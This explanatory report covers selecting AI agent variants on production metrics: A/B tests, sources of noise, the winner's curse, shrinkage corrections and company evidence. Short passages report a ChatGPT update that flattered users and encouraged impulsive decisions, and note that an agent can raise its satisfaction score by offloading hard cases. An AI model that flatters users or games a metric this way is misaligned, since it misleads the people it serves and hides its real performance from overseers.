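# Selecting agent configurations on production metrics and the winner's curse

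## Choosing agent variants by their live results

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads a request, calls software tools such as a search function or a customer database, and uses the results to choose its next step. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats the term as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if its environment is more complex, it needs less supervision, and the model determines more of the sequence of steps. Companies use agents to answer support requests, write code and do research, and they rarely keep the first version. Engineers try other prompts, models and tools, score each version and keep the highest-scoring one.

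Choosing agent variants by their live results raises the questions of how much of the winner's lead is due to chance and whether a higher score means the agent does its job better.

### What teams vary

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the "harness" as the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It explains that any test of an agent tests the harness and model together. An agent configuration, or variant, is therefore one complete version of an agent: its model, prompt, tools, memory, control code and settings. Changing any of these creates a new variant.

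*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests agent variants on live traffic. Nubank keeps separate version numbers for the agent's instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory, and an engineer builds a configuration by picking one version of each. Three versions of each part would allow 243 configurations. Nubank ran ten live variants of the agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is. The baseline could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. Later variants added a routine taken from the staff's own procedures, tools for tracking deliveries, detection of frustrated customers and the ability to reissue a card. Two of the variants used different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 needed an extra instruction to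 call its tools before replying, which GPT-4.1 had done without one. The value of one part can therefore depend on the others, so teams have to score whole configurations.

Software now makes such comparisons easy. Credal's *Agent Benchmark*, a feature of a commercial agent platform, runs up to six variants on the same test cases, with different models, timeouts, reasoning settings and temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words). *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites another agent's system prompts, reusable skills and tools by itself.

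### How a winner emerges

In an A/B test, a company splits its incoming users at random among the variants and compares the averages. With random assignment, all groups experience the same season and marketing campaigns and bring a comparable mix of problems, as *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) notes of its own tests. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case at T-Tech, which divided 19,118 customers among an old scripted bot and four new agents for nine days. The old bot closed 63.3% of conversations without a human operator, and the new agents closed between 78.6% and 85.2%.

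A/B tests are slow and expose real customers to bad variants, so most teams first run candidates on an offline task set, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a grader. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. T-Tech used 500 past conversations that its old bot had failed to handle. Nubank promotes a variant to live traffic, starting at about 1%, only if its offline scores hold steady or improve. But a variant can score better offline and do worse on live traffic. T-Tech trained one agent to answer in the style of human operators, and it won 74.2% of the decided comparisons on that style against the agent the company eventually chose. On live traffic it closed 78.6% of conversations, while the chosen agent closed 84.4%.

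The third method is an automatic loop, in which a program proposes a change, scores the new variant and keeps the change if the score goes up. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the proposer is a coding agent that can read the source code, scores and logs of every earlier version before it writes the next. *HERO* (2026) ran the same procedure for comparison, with three candidates a round over four to eleven rounds, and went back to the initial version if no candidate beat it. T-Tech's search tried 50 sets of instructions on 100 dialogues. Loops can also run on live users. *A/B Agent* (2026) tested automatically written recommendation strategies in rounds, each on 10% of production traffic, against a control group of equal size. Automatic loops are fast. According to Fortune (2026), Shopify's chief executive Tobias Lütke left one running overnight, and it finished 37 experiments with a reported 19%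 gain.

All three methods usually compare the candidates with an incumbent, the variant now in use. Pedro Tabacof, a machine-learning scientist at Intercom, which sells the support agent Fin, told Anthropic that his company tests even minor changes against its production baseline.

### The metric, the true value and the goal

Suppose a company tests 20 variants of a support agent on 1,000 conversations each, and about 70% of the conversations end in a resolution. This rate is realistic, since Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average of 67% for Fin across more than 7,000 customer teams.

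The resolution rate is a production metric, a number computed from real use. Others are the share of replies that get a thumbs-up, the share of an agent's edits that users keep, and the share of users who come back the next day. The 20,000 conversations in the example are the selection set, the traffic or tasks whose results decide which variant stays. Held-out data are traffic or tasks that played no part in the choice. They stop being held out once somebody uses them to make another choice. Kapoor and colleagues found that many public agent benchmarks have no adequate held-out set.

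Each variant also has a true value on the metric, namely the average it would score over unlimited fresh use. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of automatic harness search, writes this for a model $M$ and harness $H$ as

$$J(M,H) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is one run of the agent on it and $r$ is the score. The average runs over all the tasks that might arrive and over all the ways the agent might handle each of them. Nobody observes $J$. A team sees a sample.

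The goal is what the team wants the agent to achieve, which here is solving customers' problems, and the metric only approximates it. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent reporting* that Intercom labels a conversation "assumed resolved" when the customer leaves without asking for a person or giving negative feedback. A conversation gets the same label if the customer reads a wrong answer and gives up without saying so.

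The standard error says how far a measured score typically lies from the true value through chance alone. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$ over $n$ independent conversations, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145.$$

The standard error is 1.45 percentage points for each of the 20 variants. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a variant that scores 72% could easily have a true value of 70% or 74%. The difference between two variants has a larger standard error, about 2.05 points. To halve these standard errors, the company would need four times the traffic.

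### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from which customers happen to write in, since one variant may get a few more simple questions than another. Some comes from the agent itself, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can handle the same request well one time and badly the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total. In a worked example by Miller, where task difficulty is spread evenly from hopeless to trivial, the model's randomness makes up two thirds of the variance. On an offline set, a team can reduce this part by running each task several times and averaging the results. Two runs cut the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. A live customer asks only once, so in production the team can reduce the noise only by collecting more conversations.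 The 1.45 points already include both kinds of noise.

An agent's own randomness is easy to underestimate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of its coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across agents. Anyone who treated the ten runs as ten variants would have picked a winner among identical agents. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Scores on single tasks vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run of a task and 0.10 on its third.

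Repeat customers cause a different problem. If one person opens five conversations about the same stubborn fault, the company learns less than it would from five separate customers, but the formula treats the conversations as independent. Miller shows how much this can matter for groups of related test questions. In a set of maths problems, each translated into several languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. In a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times the naive one. A factor of 1.9 would raise the 1.45 points in the running example to about 2.7. Stoianov and colleagues assigned each customer to a single variant and resampled customers rather than individual conversations when they computed their intervals.

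Graders are another source of error. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues had several language models judge the same conversations with a short handwritten rubric. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version agreed no more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). After an automatic rewrite of the rubric, kappa rose to 0.745. Anthropic warns that vague tasks can also lead two competent graders to opposite verdicts. Random grading errors make real differences look smaller. If a grader reverses one verdict in ten, a true gap of five points between two variants shows up, on average, as four. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also identifies the environment as a source of error, for instance when outside services respond slowly.

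These problems are worst with small task sets. Anthropic reasonably recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent have large effects. But with 50 tasks and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the simple formula for it is unreliable below a few hundred tasks. One advantage of offline sets is that every variant runs on the same tasks, so a team can compare scores task by task, which cancels much of the noise from task difficulty.

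### Why a winner may disappoint

A team that picks the highest-scoring of 20 variants on a noisy metric tends to pick one whose score was raised by chance, which is known as the winner's curse. Chance can also inflate early results from small tests. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test on about 2,700 users of a conversational assistant, in which the share of users who solved their problem alone rose by 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. The gain was smaller on fuller traffic. The problem can be much worse in automatic loops with tiny selection sets. In one experiment in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), loops that scored variants on 16 items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy.

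The metric may also differ from the goal. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. But the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. A metric can also rise because different cases count towards it. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent's satisfaction score usually improves if the agent passes hard cases and angry customers to human staff. A rise in the measured score without a matching gain in the goal is metric gaming, even if nobody intended it.

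Finally, conditions may have changed since the test. Users may react to a new version because it is new, and that reaction fades. The mix of customers may shift. A launch may also interact with other launches. OpenAI suspected that several changes in its update had together made the model flatter users, though each had looked beneficial alone. Ordinary drift can be sizeable too. T-Tech's chosen agent closed 80.8% of conversations in its final eight-day test and between 84.4% and 87.8% in the weeks after launch, though Stoianov and colleagues caution that the traffic may have been different in those weeks.

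From here on, this report focuses on luck and the gap between the metric and the goal. It discusses changed conditions only because they can be mistaken for either problem.

### Telling luck from a bad metric

To distinguish luck from a metric that doesn't match the goal, a team first measures the same metric again on fresh data. The incumbent should run at the same time, on users drawn at random from the same traffic, so that a change in season or customer mix affects both variants. Any part of the lead that came from luck will tend to vanish. An error caused by the metric itself will remain about as large as before, so the team then measures the goal by another method, such as having experts read a sample of conversations or counting how many customers return with the same problem.

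T-Tech did both. In the nine-day trial, its chosen agent beat the old bot by 21.1 points. Most of that lead remained in a second test, at 17.5 points, with about 17,500 new conversations on each side. Luck probably explains only part of the 3.6-point drop, because the company had picked from just three in-house candidates and the drop is roughly three times the standard error implied by the sample sizes. Something about the traffic may also have changed.

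The metric could still have missed the goal, since a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem, as Stoianov and colleagues say. Here the other measures mostly agreed with the metric. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and experts found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. Customer satisfaction fell slightly, from 4.45 to 4.38, but the difference was within the noise.

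For OpenAI's update, the first step alone would probably have been useless, because a second group of users would most likely have enjoyed the flattery as much as the first. The warning came from a different kind of measurement. Some of the company's expert testers reported before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the A/B test.

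## Why the best measured variant is overestimated

In the running example of 20 support agents with 1,000 conversations each, if the company repeated the test many times, each agent's scores would average out to its true performance. The highest of the 20 scores in each test would still be too high on average, because the company picks it for being high, and good luck helps make it high.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The winner is the variant with the highest score, and the best variant is the one with the highest true value. This means the winner's score is at least as high as the best variant's, while its true value is no higher. So the winner's score exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best variant's score exceeds its own. The best variant is the same in every repetition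 of the test, so its excess averages zero. The winner's excess therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the company is certain to pick the best variant.

### How much of the lead is luck

To calculate the excess, suppose that the variants' true values have variance $s^2$ around their average, and that chance adds noise with variance $e^2$ to each score. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of each other. In the running example, $e$ is the standard error of 1.45 points. Let $s$ be 1 point, so that about two thirds of the variants have true rates between 69% and 71%.

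A variant's measured distance from the average is its true distance plus its noise. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = \sqrt{1+2.1} \approx 1.76$ points. Write $k(K)$ for the average height of the largest of $K$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 candidates it is 1.87, and the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

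$$\text{measured lead} = k(K)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = 1.87 \times 1.76 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a short program for twice this constant, which is the expected distance between the largest and the smallest draw, along with an approximation that amounts to

$$k(K) \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-0.375}{K+0.25}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ takes a proportion and gives the value below which that proportion of draws from a standard normal distribution falls. The constant is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The simpler approximation $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is much too high for this many candidates. With four candidates, it gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03.

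The next step is to find out how much of a measured lead is real. Imagine a plot of true values against scores for a very large number of variants. The noise is unrelated to the true values, so the covariance of the two is $s^2$, and the best-fitting line through the points has the slope $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. This is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences. The company looked only at the scores when it made its choice, so the same share applies to the winner:

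$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times \text{measured lead} = \frac{1}{3.1}\times 3.3 \approx 1.1 \text{ points}.$$

The measurement overstates the winner's resolution rate by the remaining 2.2 points. If the average variant resolves 70% of conversations, the winner scores about 73.3% when measured but resolves about 71.1% afterwards.

If all 20 agents were identical, $s$ would be zero and the winner would still lead the average by $1.87 \times 1.45 \approx 2.7$ points. A team that sees only the winner's lead would have trouble telling a 2.7-point lead from a 3.3-point one.

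*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same result for programs that rewrite their own prompts, and points out that animal breeders have long used it. In the breeder's equation, the offspring of selected parents exceed the herd's average by only the heritable part of the parents' lead. To test the formula, the experimenters picked the best rewrite on some of their held-out tasks and scored it again on the rest. Across nine settings, the real share of the lead differed from $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated this share where the true values had long tails, which in these experiments came from a few disastrous rewrites. A disastrous rewrite raises $s$ by widening the spread of true values, but it doesn't increase the differences among the good rewrites.

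The winner's gain over the incumbent may also be smaller than its lead over the average variant. If the incumbent runs alongside on fresh traffic and is exactly as good as the average variant, the measured and true figures stay the same, because the noise in the incumbent's own score averages zero. But a well-tuned incumbent may be better than most of the changes people propose to it. If it is 1 point better than the average variant, the winner has a measured gain of 2.3 points and a true gain of less than 0.1.

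### Candidates, traffic and true differences

The table changes one thing at a time in the example. All leads are in percentage points over the average variant.

| Setting | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, 1,000 conversations each, $s$ = 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 variants | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 variants | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 250 conversations each | 5.7 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
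| 4,000 conversations each | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| $s$ = 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| $s$ = 2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Adding more variants slowly increases both the overstatement and the true lead, in the same proportion. In this model, the share of the measured lead that is due to luck therefore depends only on $s$ and $e$, and it is about two thirds with either 5 or 100 variants.

That comparison favors testing many variants because each one gets 1,000 conversations, however many there are. A company with only 20,000 conversations has to divide them among the variants. With 10 variants, the winner's measured lead is 2.2 points and its true lead is 1.1. With 100 variants, each gets only 200 conversations, and the measured lead grows to 8.5 points while the true lead falls to 0.7. Beyond about 15 variants, adding more increases the measured lead but makes the chosen agent slightly worse.

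As traffic increases, the winner's measured lead falls and its true lead rises. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that, among equally good models, the winner's inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, as is the standard error. By this rule, the 2.7-point overstatement for the 20 identical agents would fall to about 1.35 points with 4,000 conversations each. If the agents differ, the overstatement falls faster, here from 2.2 to 0.8 points, because which agent wins depends more on true differences as traffic grows.

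Xu and colleagues estimated how much the top score is inflated on 14 public benchmarks. They redrew each benchmark's tasks at random thousands of times, ranked the models again each time, and compared the winner's score on the redrawn tasks with its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries were scored on 500 real programming problems, two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

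Scores were more inflated on small task sets. On the airline part of Tau2-Bench, which tests customer service agents on 50 tasks, the leader's score fell from 69.0% to 65.9% after the adjustment, even though only seven models had competed. On the telecom part, with 114 tasks, the adjustment was just 0.2 points because one model was clearly ahead. As a more direct check, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points across the benchmarks. This is broadly in line with the estimates, since half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of a whole one. These figures cover only the choice among published entries. A developer who tries several versions and submits the best adds further overstatement.

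### Candidates that resemble one another

If the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified were equally good and had independent scores near 79% on its 500 tasks, the formula would give an inflation of nearly 5 points. The estimate of 0.9 points is far lower, probably for two reasons. Most entries are too weak to win by luck, so only a few are really competing for first place. All entries also attempt the same 500 tasks, so much of the luck in their scores is shared.

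Only the noise specific to each variant affects which one wins, so its variance should replace $e^2$ in the formula. Shared noise, such as from an easy task set, shifts every score and leaves the lead over the average variant unchanged. In the prompt-rewriting experiments of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, variant-specific noise made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain. If the 20 support agents shared half of their noise variance, the winner's true lead would rise from 1.1 to 1.3 points and the overstatement would fall from 2.2 to 1.4. This improvement applies mostly to offline task sets, because each customer in a live A/B test meets only one variant.

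Comparing the challengers with the incumbent adds another kind of shared noise, because the company subtracts the same incumbent score from all 20 scores. If the incumbent scored low by chance, every challenger looks better. This error averages zero over many tests, but in any one test it shifts all the measured gains by the same amount.

Similar candidates also tend to have similar true values. Twenty rewordings of one prompt probably differ much less than twenty agents with different models and tools. With $s$ at half a point and the noise unchanged, the winner's true lead is 0.3 points, and about nine tenths of its measured lead is luck. If the rewordings run on the same tasks and give mostly the same answers, the specific noise shrinks as well, because only tasks on which two variants get different results contribute to the difference in their scores. Near-copies can therefore produce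 more or less overstatement than varied candidates, depending on whether the spread in true values or the specific noise shrinks faster.

### Auctions, optimizers and significance tests

The phrase "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about the poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and the companies' experts estimate its value correctly on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the tract's value. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million, which suggests how far such estimates can vary. A later paper, *On Competitive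 Bidding*, supported the engineers' argument with a formal model.

Thaler separates two versions of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the other, the winner may still make a profit, but a smaller one than it expected. Only the shortfall from expectations carries over to choosing an agent, because the company doesn't pay more when its estimate is higher. The choice also differs from an auction in that the company has one estimate for each of many variants, while an auction has many people estimating the value of one object. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less, and they should bid less the more rivals they have, but this seems to be hard in practice. In one experiment Thaler describes, business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects worth $8 each. Their average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was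 $10.01.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, applied the problem to a single decision maker who ranks options by their estimated value, as happens when choosing among agents. In their example there are three options, and each estimate has a standard error of one unit. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 units on average. If the options differ, the expected disappointment is smaller, but it remains even when the decision maker usually picks the best one. With true values one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 units. With values two units apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21 units. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a simulation mistake had made the original ones too low. The original paper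 gave a disappointment of 0.22 units for values one unit apart.

Combining many small choices can also inflate the estimate, even when each choice is between only two variants. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls his work on decision trees, in which someone makes many two-way choices and then combines their estimated values. Suppose that the company has two identical agents with 1,000 conversations each, spread evenly over ten topics. If it picks one agent for all topics, the winner's score is about 0.8 points too high. If it picks the better-scoring agent separately for each topic, each choice is based on only 100 conversations per agent, and the combined score is about 2.6 points too high.

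Regression to the mean is broader than either curse because it also affects low scores. Whenever a measurement contains noise, a second measurement tends to lie closer to the average than an extreme first one did. The lowest-scoring of the 20 agents has a measured score 3.3 points below the average, but its true score is only 1.1 points below, so a team that drops its worst performers after a short test throws away better agents than it thinks. The winner's measured lead over the runner-up is about 0.8 points on average, while the true lead is under 0.3. Xu and colleagues call this distortion across the ranking rank-induced bias, and it becomes a winner's curse when somebody uses the top score as a forecast.

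A single candidate can also be overestimated if people act on or report only results that pass a threshold. Suppose the company tests one new agent against the incumbent, with 1,000 conversations on each side. The standard error of the difference is 2.05 points, so the measured gain has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true gain is 2 points, the agent passes about one time in six, and when it passes, its measured gain averages 5.1 points. With 16,000 conversations on each side, it would nearly always pass and the exaggeration would almost disappear.

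A lower threshold does not remove the problem if most changes are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change whose true effect is one standard error below zero, in a system that accepts any positive measured gain. When such a change is accepted, its measured effect exceeds its true effect by an average of 1.53 standard errors. In the support example, a change that makes the metric about 2 points worse would show an average gain of about 1 point whenever it was accepted. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error (M for magnitude). It often occurs together with the error from choosing a maximum, since many teams pick the best of several variants and then require it to beat the incumbent by some margin.

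### When a wrong score leads to a wrong choice

The winner's curse is an error in the forecast, and the choice itself may still be right, as Gelman stresses about the optimizer's curse. If every variant has the same amount of noise, the fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ is the same for all of them, so the correction shrinks every lead by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. The top scorer is still the best choice, even though two thirds of its lead is luck.

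Overestimating the gain does harm when the decision depends on its size. Suppose the winning agent uses a more expensive model, and the extra cost is justified only if the resolution rate rises by at least 2 points. A team that relies on the measured lead of 3.3 points would switch, even though the true lead is 1.1 points.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give names to the different errors involved. The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus the winner's own true value. The global winner's curse is the same measured score minus the true value of the best variant in the test, which may be another one. Regret is the best variant's true value minus the winner's true value. It follows that

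$$\text{selective winner's curse} - \text{global winner's curse} = \text{regret}.$$

In the running example, the best of the 20 agents has a true lead of about 1.9 points over the average. The winner has a measured lead of 3.3 points but a true lead of 1.1, so the selective curse is 2.2 points. The winner's measured lead is also 1.4 points higher than the best agent's true lead, and this difference is the global curse. The regret is 0.8 points, the difference between the true leads of the best agent and the winner.

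To predict the resolution rate after launch, a team needs the selective curse, which is what "overstatement" measures here. The global curse matters to a team that wants to know how good the best of its 20 candidates is. Regret is how much worse the chosen agent performs than the best candidate. It depends only on which agent the team chose, so revising the winner's score afterwards doesn't reduce it. Berman and colleagues compared correction methods on all three quantities and found that none was best for every purpose.

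Regret and the winner's curse can even move in opposite directions. For two variants whose true values differ by $d$, with a standard error of $\mathrm{SE}$ for the measured difference, Berman and colleagues give the expected regret as

$$d \times \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\mathrm{SE}}\right),$$

the size of the loss times the chance of a wrong pick. With 1,000 conversations per variant, SE is 2.05 points. If the two agents are equally good, regret is zero, because there is no wrong pick, and the selective curse is at its largest, about 0.8 points. If one agent is 5 points better, the company almost never picks the other, and regret is below 0.1 points. Regret peaks in between, at a true difference of about 1.5 points, and even there it is only about a third of a point. So a close race between two variants does little damage to the choice and a lot to the forecast.

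Unequal sample sizes are more dangerous, because the agent with the highest score may then be the wrong choice. They are common in production, where new variants often start on a small slice of traffic, about 1% in Nubank's case. Suppose that ten of the 20 agents have 4,000 conversations each and the other ten have 250 each, with the same spread of true values in both groups. The best scorer in the small-sample group leads the average by 4.7 points in expectation, and the best scorer in the large-sample group by 1.9. The company will usually pick the agent with 250 conversations. But smaller samples are noisier, so only 11% of that agent's lead is real, compared with 66% in the large-sample group. The expected true leads are 0.5 and 1.2 points, so the agent from the large-sample group is the better choice despite its lower score.

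The remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to multiply each variant's lead by its own share before comparing the variants. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if the assumed spread of true values is correct, the variant with the highest adjusted score is on average at least as good as the one with the highest raw score, and its adjusted score is right on average. If the assumed spread is wrong, some of the bias remains.

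All of these results require each variant's score to be right on average before anyone chooses. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), this holds in an ordinary A/B test that compares a limited number of options, each applied to everyone in its group. It can fail when a predictive model fills in outcomes that nobody observed, for instance when a team uses old logs to guess how customers would have reacted to an agent they never used. The model will overestimate some options, and a search for the best one tends to select those. Bastani and colleagues simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no method of assignment could beat a random one. The standard model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data does not reliably solve this, because a model trained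 on the second half can make the same mistakes as one trained on the first. Such a team has to run the chosen agent on real customers and measure the results.

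## How much product experiments overstate their gains

Online companies such as Airbnb, Amazon, Netflix and Meta used A/B tests to decide which features to launch long before anyone chose AI agents that way. Some also add up the measured gains from a year's launches and use the totals to decide which product groups get more resources. These companies' records are the closest thing to long-run evidence of how large the winner's curse becomes when companies select on production metrics.

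### Why the measured gains add up to too much

Giorgio Martini, an economist at the A/B testing company Eppo, thinks every data team eventually adds up the gains from its winning tests and gets an implausibly large total that exceeds the metric's actual growth.

*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) analyzes this overstatement at Airbnb, which launched features whose tests showed a statistically significant gain. Luck helps features pass that threshold, so most of the errors in their estimated gains are overestimates, and adding up the gains from many launches does not cancel them out.

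Let $a_i$ be the true effect of feature $i$, $\sigma_i$ the standard error of its measured effect, and $c_i$ the measured effect it needs for a launch. If the noise is normal, the measured total exceeds the true total of the launched features by an average of

$$\text{bias} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c_i-a_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The sum covers every feature the company tested, including those it rejected. Each term is the chance that the feature passes, $1-\Phi(z)$, times its average overstatement if it does pass, $\sigma_i\varphi(z)/(1-\Phi(z))$, with $z=(c_i-a_i)/\sigma_i$. The chance of passing cancels out. A feature adds most to the bias when its true effect lies exactly at the threshold, because luck then decides whether it passes. Features far below the threshold almost never launch, and features far above it launch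 whatever their luck.

The earlier support-agent test had 1,000 conversations on each side, a true gain of 2 points and a threshold of about 4. Its term in the formula is 2.05 × 0.246, or about 0.5 points. If the company tests 20 such changes, it launches 3.25 of them on average, with a true total gain of 6.5 points and a measured total of 16.6.

The formula needs the true effects, which nobody knows, so Lee and Shen used the measured effects instead. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that this can correct the total for a group of launches but not the estimate for any one feature. Using measured effects also makes the correction imprecise. With a 5% significance threshold, the expected correction is almost twice the actual bias for a feature with no effect, and about 30% too small for a feature exactly at the threshold. When a reader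 sent Gelman Airbnb's account of the problem, he replied in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"* that the right approach was a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together. Amazon and Meta later used similar methods.

### Amazon's launches in 2023

In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler (2024) added up the measured gains from features that met Amazon's standard launch criteria in 2023. The features came from 12 product groups, and the metric was an undisclosed measure of engagement. Kessler then recalculated the total after shrinking each measured effect towards the average effect, by more for noisier tests. The corrected total was 41% of the original, so if the correction is right, the measured gains were about 2.4 times the true gains.

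The correction also changed how the groups compared. One group kept 58% of its measured gains and another kept only a fifth. Before the correction, the second group's gains were slightly larger than those of one of its neighbors, but afterwards they were about half as large. A company that divides its budget by face-value totals therefore tends to reward groups whose tests are noisy. The ordinary 95% interval does not reveal this overstatement. For Amazon's face-value total, it extended only 3% on either side, because it accounts for random error in each test but not for the selection.

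The 41% comes from two calculations on the same data, because Amazon did not run the features again. The figure depends on Kessler's assumption about the spread of true effects. In simulations based on Amazon's tests, the corrected total was less biased than the face-value total unless the company underestimated the variance of the true effects by a factor of more than four. Kessler also assumed that every test followed the same launch rule and that features don't change each other's effects.

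### Checks on fresh data

Deng and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split each experiment's users into two groups. They treated the first group as the original test and the second as a repeat. In the first group, 168 experiments had a p-value below 0.1, compared with about 103 expected if none of the changes had any effect. The measured effects in these experiments were generally closer to zero in the second group. The effects shrank more in experiments with fewer than 20 million users, and very large effects needed hardly any correction.

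*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger check because it uses 167 experiments, from several business units, that Meta ran a second time on new samples. The measured effect, expressed as a relative change in the metric, differed from the repeat by 0.128 percentage points on average. Shrinking all the effects by one common rule, as Kessler did, reduced the average error to 0.112 points. Adjusting each experiment separately, while barely changing very large effects, reduced it to 0.101 points, 21% less than with no shrinkage. No method could bring the error to zero, because the repeats are noisy too. These errors also include underestimates, so they can't be compared directly with Amazon's factor of 2.4.

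Mudd and colleagues found that the common rule shrank the measured gains of Meta's winners too much, because a few changes had much larger effects than a bell curve would predict. If the same is true at Amazon, its launches achieved more than 41% of their measured gains.

At Netflix, the winner's curse affected the choice of a launch rule. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the company would have gained from 123 past A/B tests under three rules. They picked each test's winner on one part of its users, measured the gain on the rest, and repeated this so that every part was used once for measurement. Totals that used the same users for both steps were consistently higher. Those totals also put one new rule far ahead of another, although the two performed about equally well when measured on separate users. Both new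 rules beat the existing one, and Netflix adopted a new rule with an estimated 33% more gain (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09).

Netflix often selects variants on a quick substitute for the result it cares about, such as engagement instead of long-term retention. Picking the winner on engagement also inflates the estimated retention gain, even though nobody selected on retention. Very engaged users are more likely to stay subscribed, so a variant that happens to receive more of them looks better on both measures. Chou and colleagues show that with small samples, this shared noise can make a poor substitute look better than a good one. Running more tests doesn't help, because the bias depends on the number of users in each test.

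### Holdout groups

A long-term holdout group avoids most of these assumptions. The company keeps a random group of users off all the launches for several months, then compares them with everyone else. Because the company didn't use this comparison to choose any feature, luck in the original tests can't inflate the measured gain. Martini cautions that holdouts require scale and maturity that many companies don't have.

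A holdout can reveal a large overstatement without being very precise. In the support example, with 1,000 conversations in the holdout and 1,000 outside it, the standard error would be about 2 points, which is small enough to distinguish the true total of 6.5 points from the measured 16.6.

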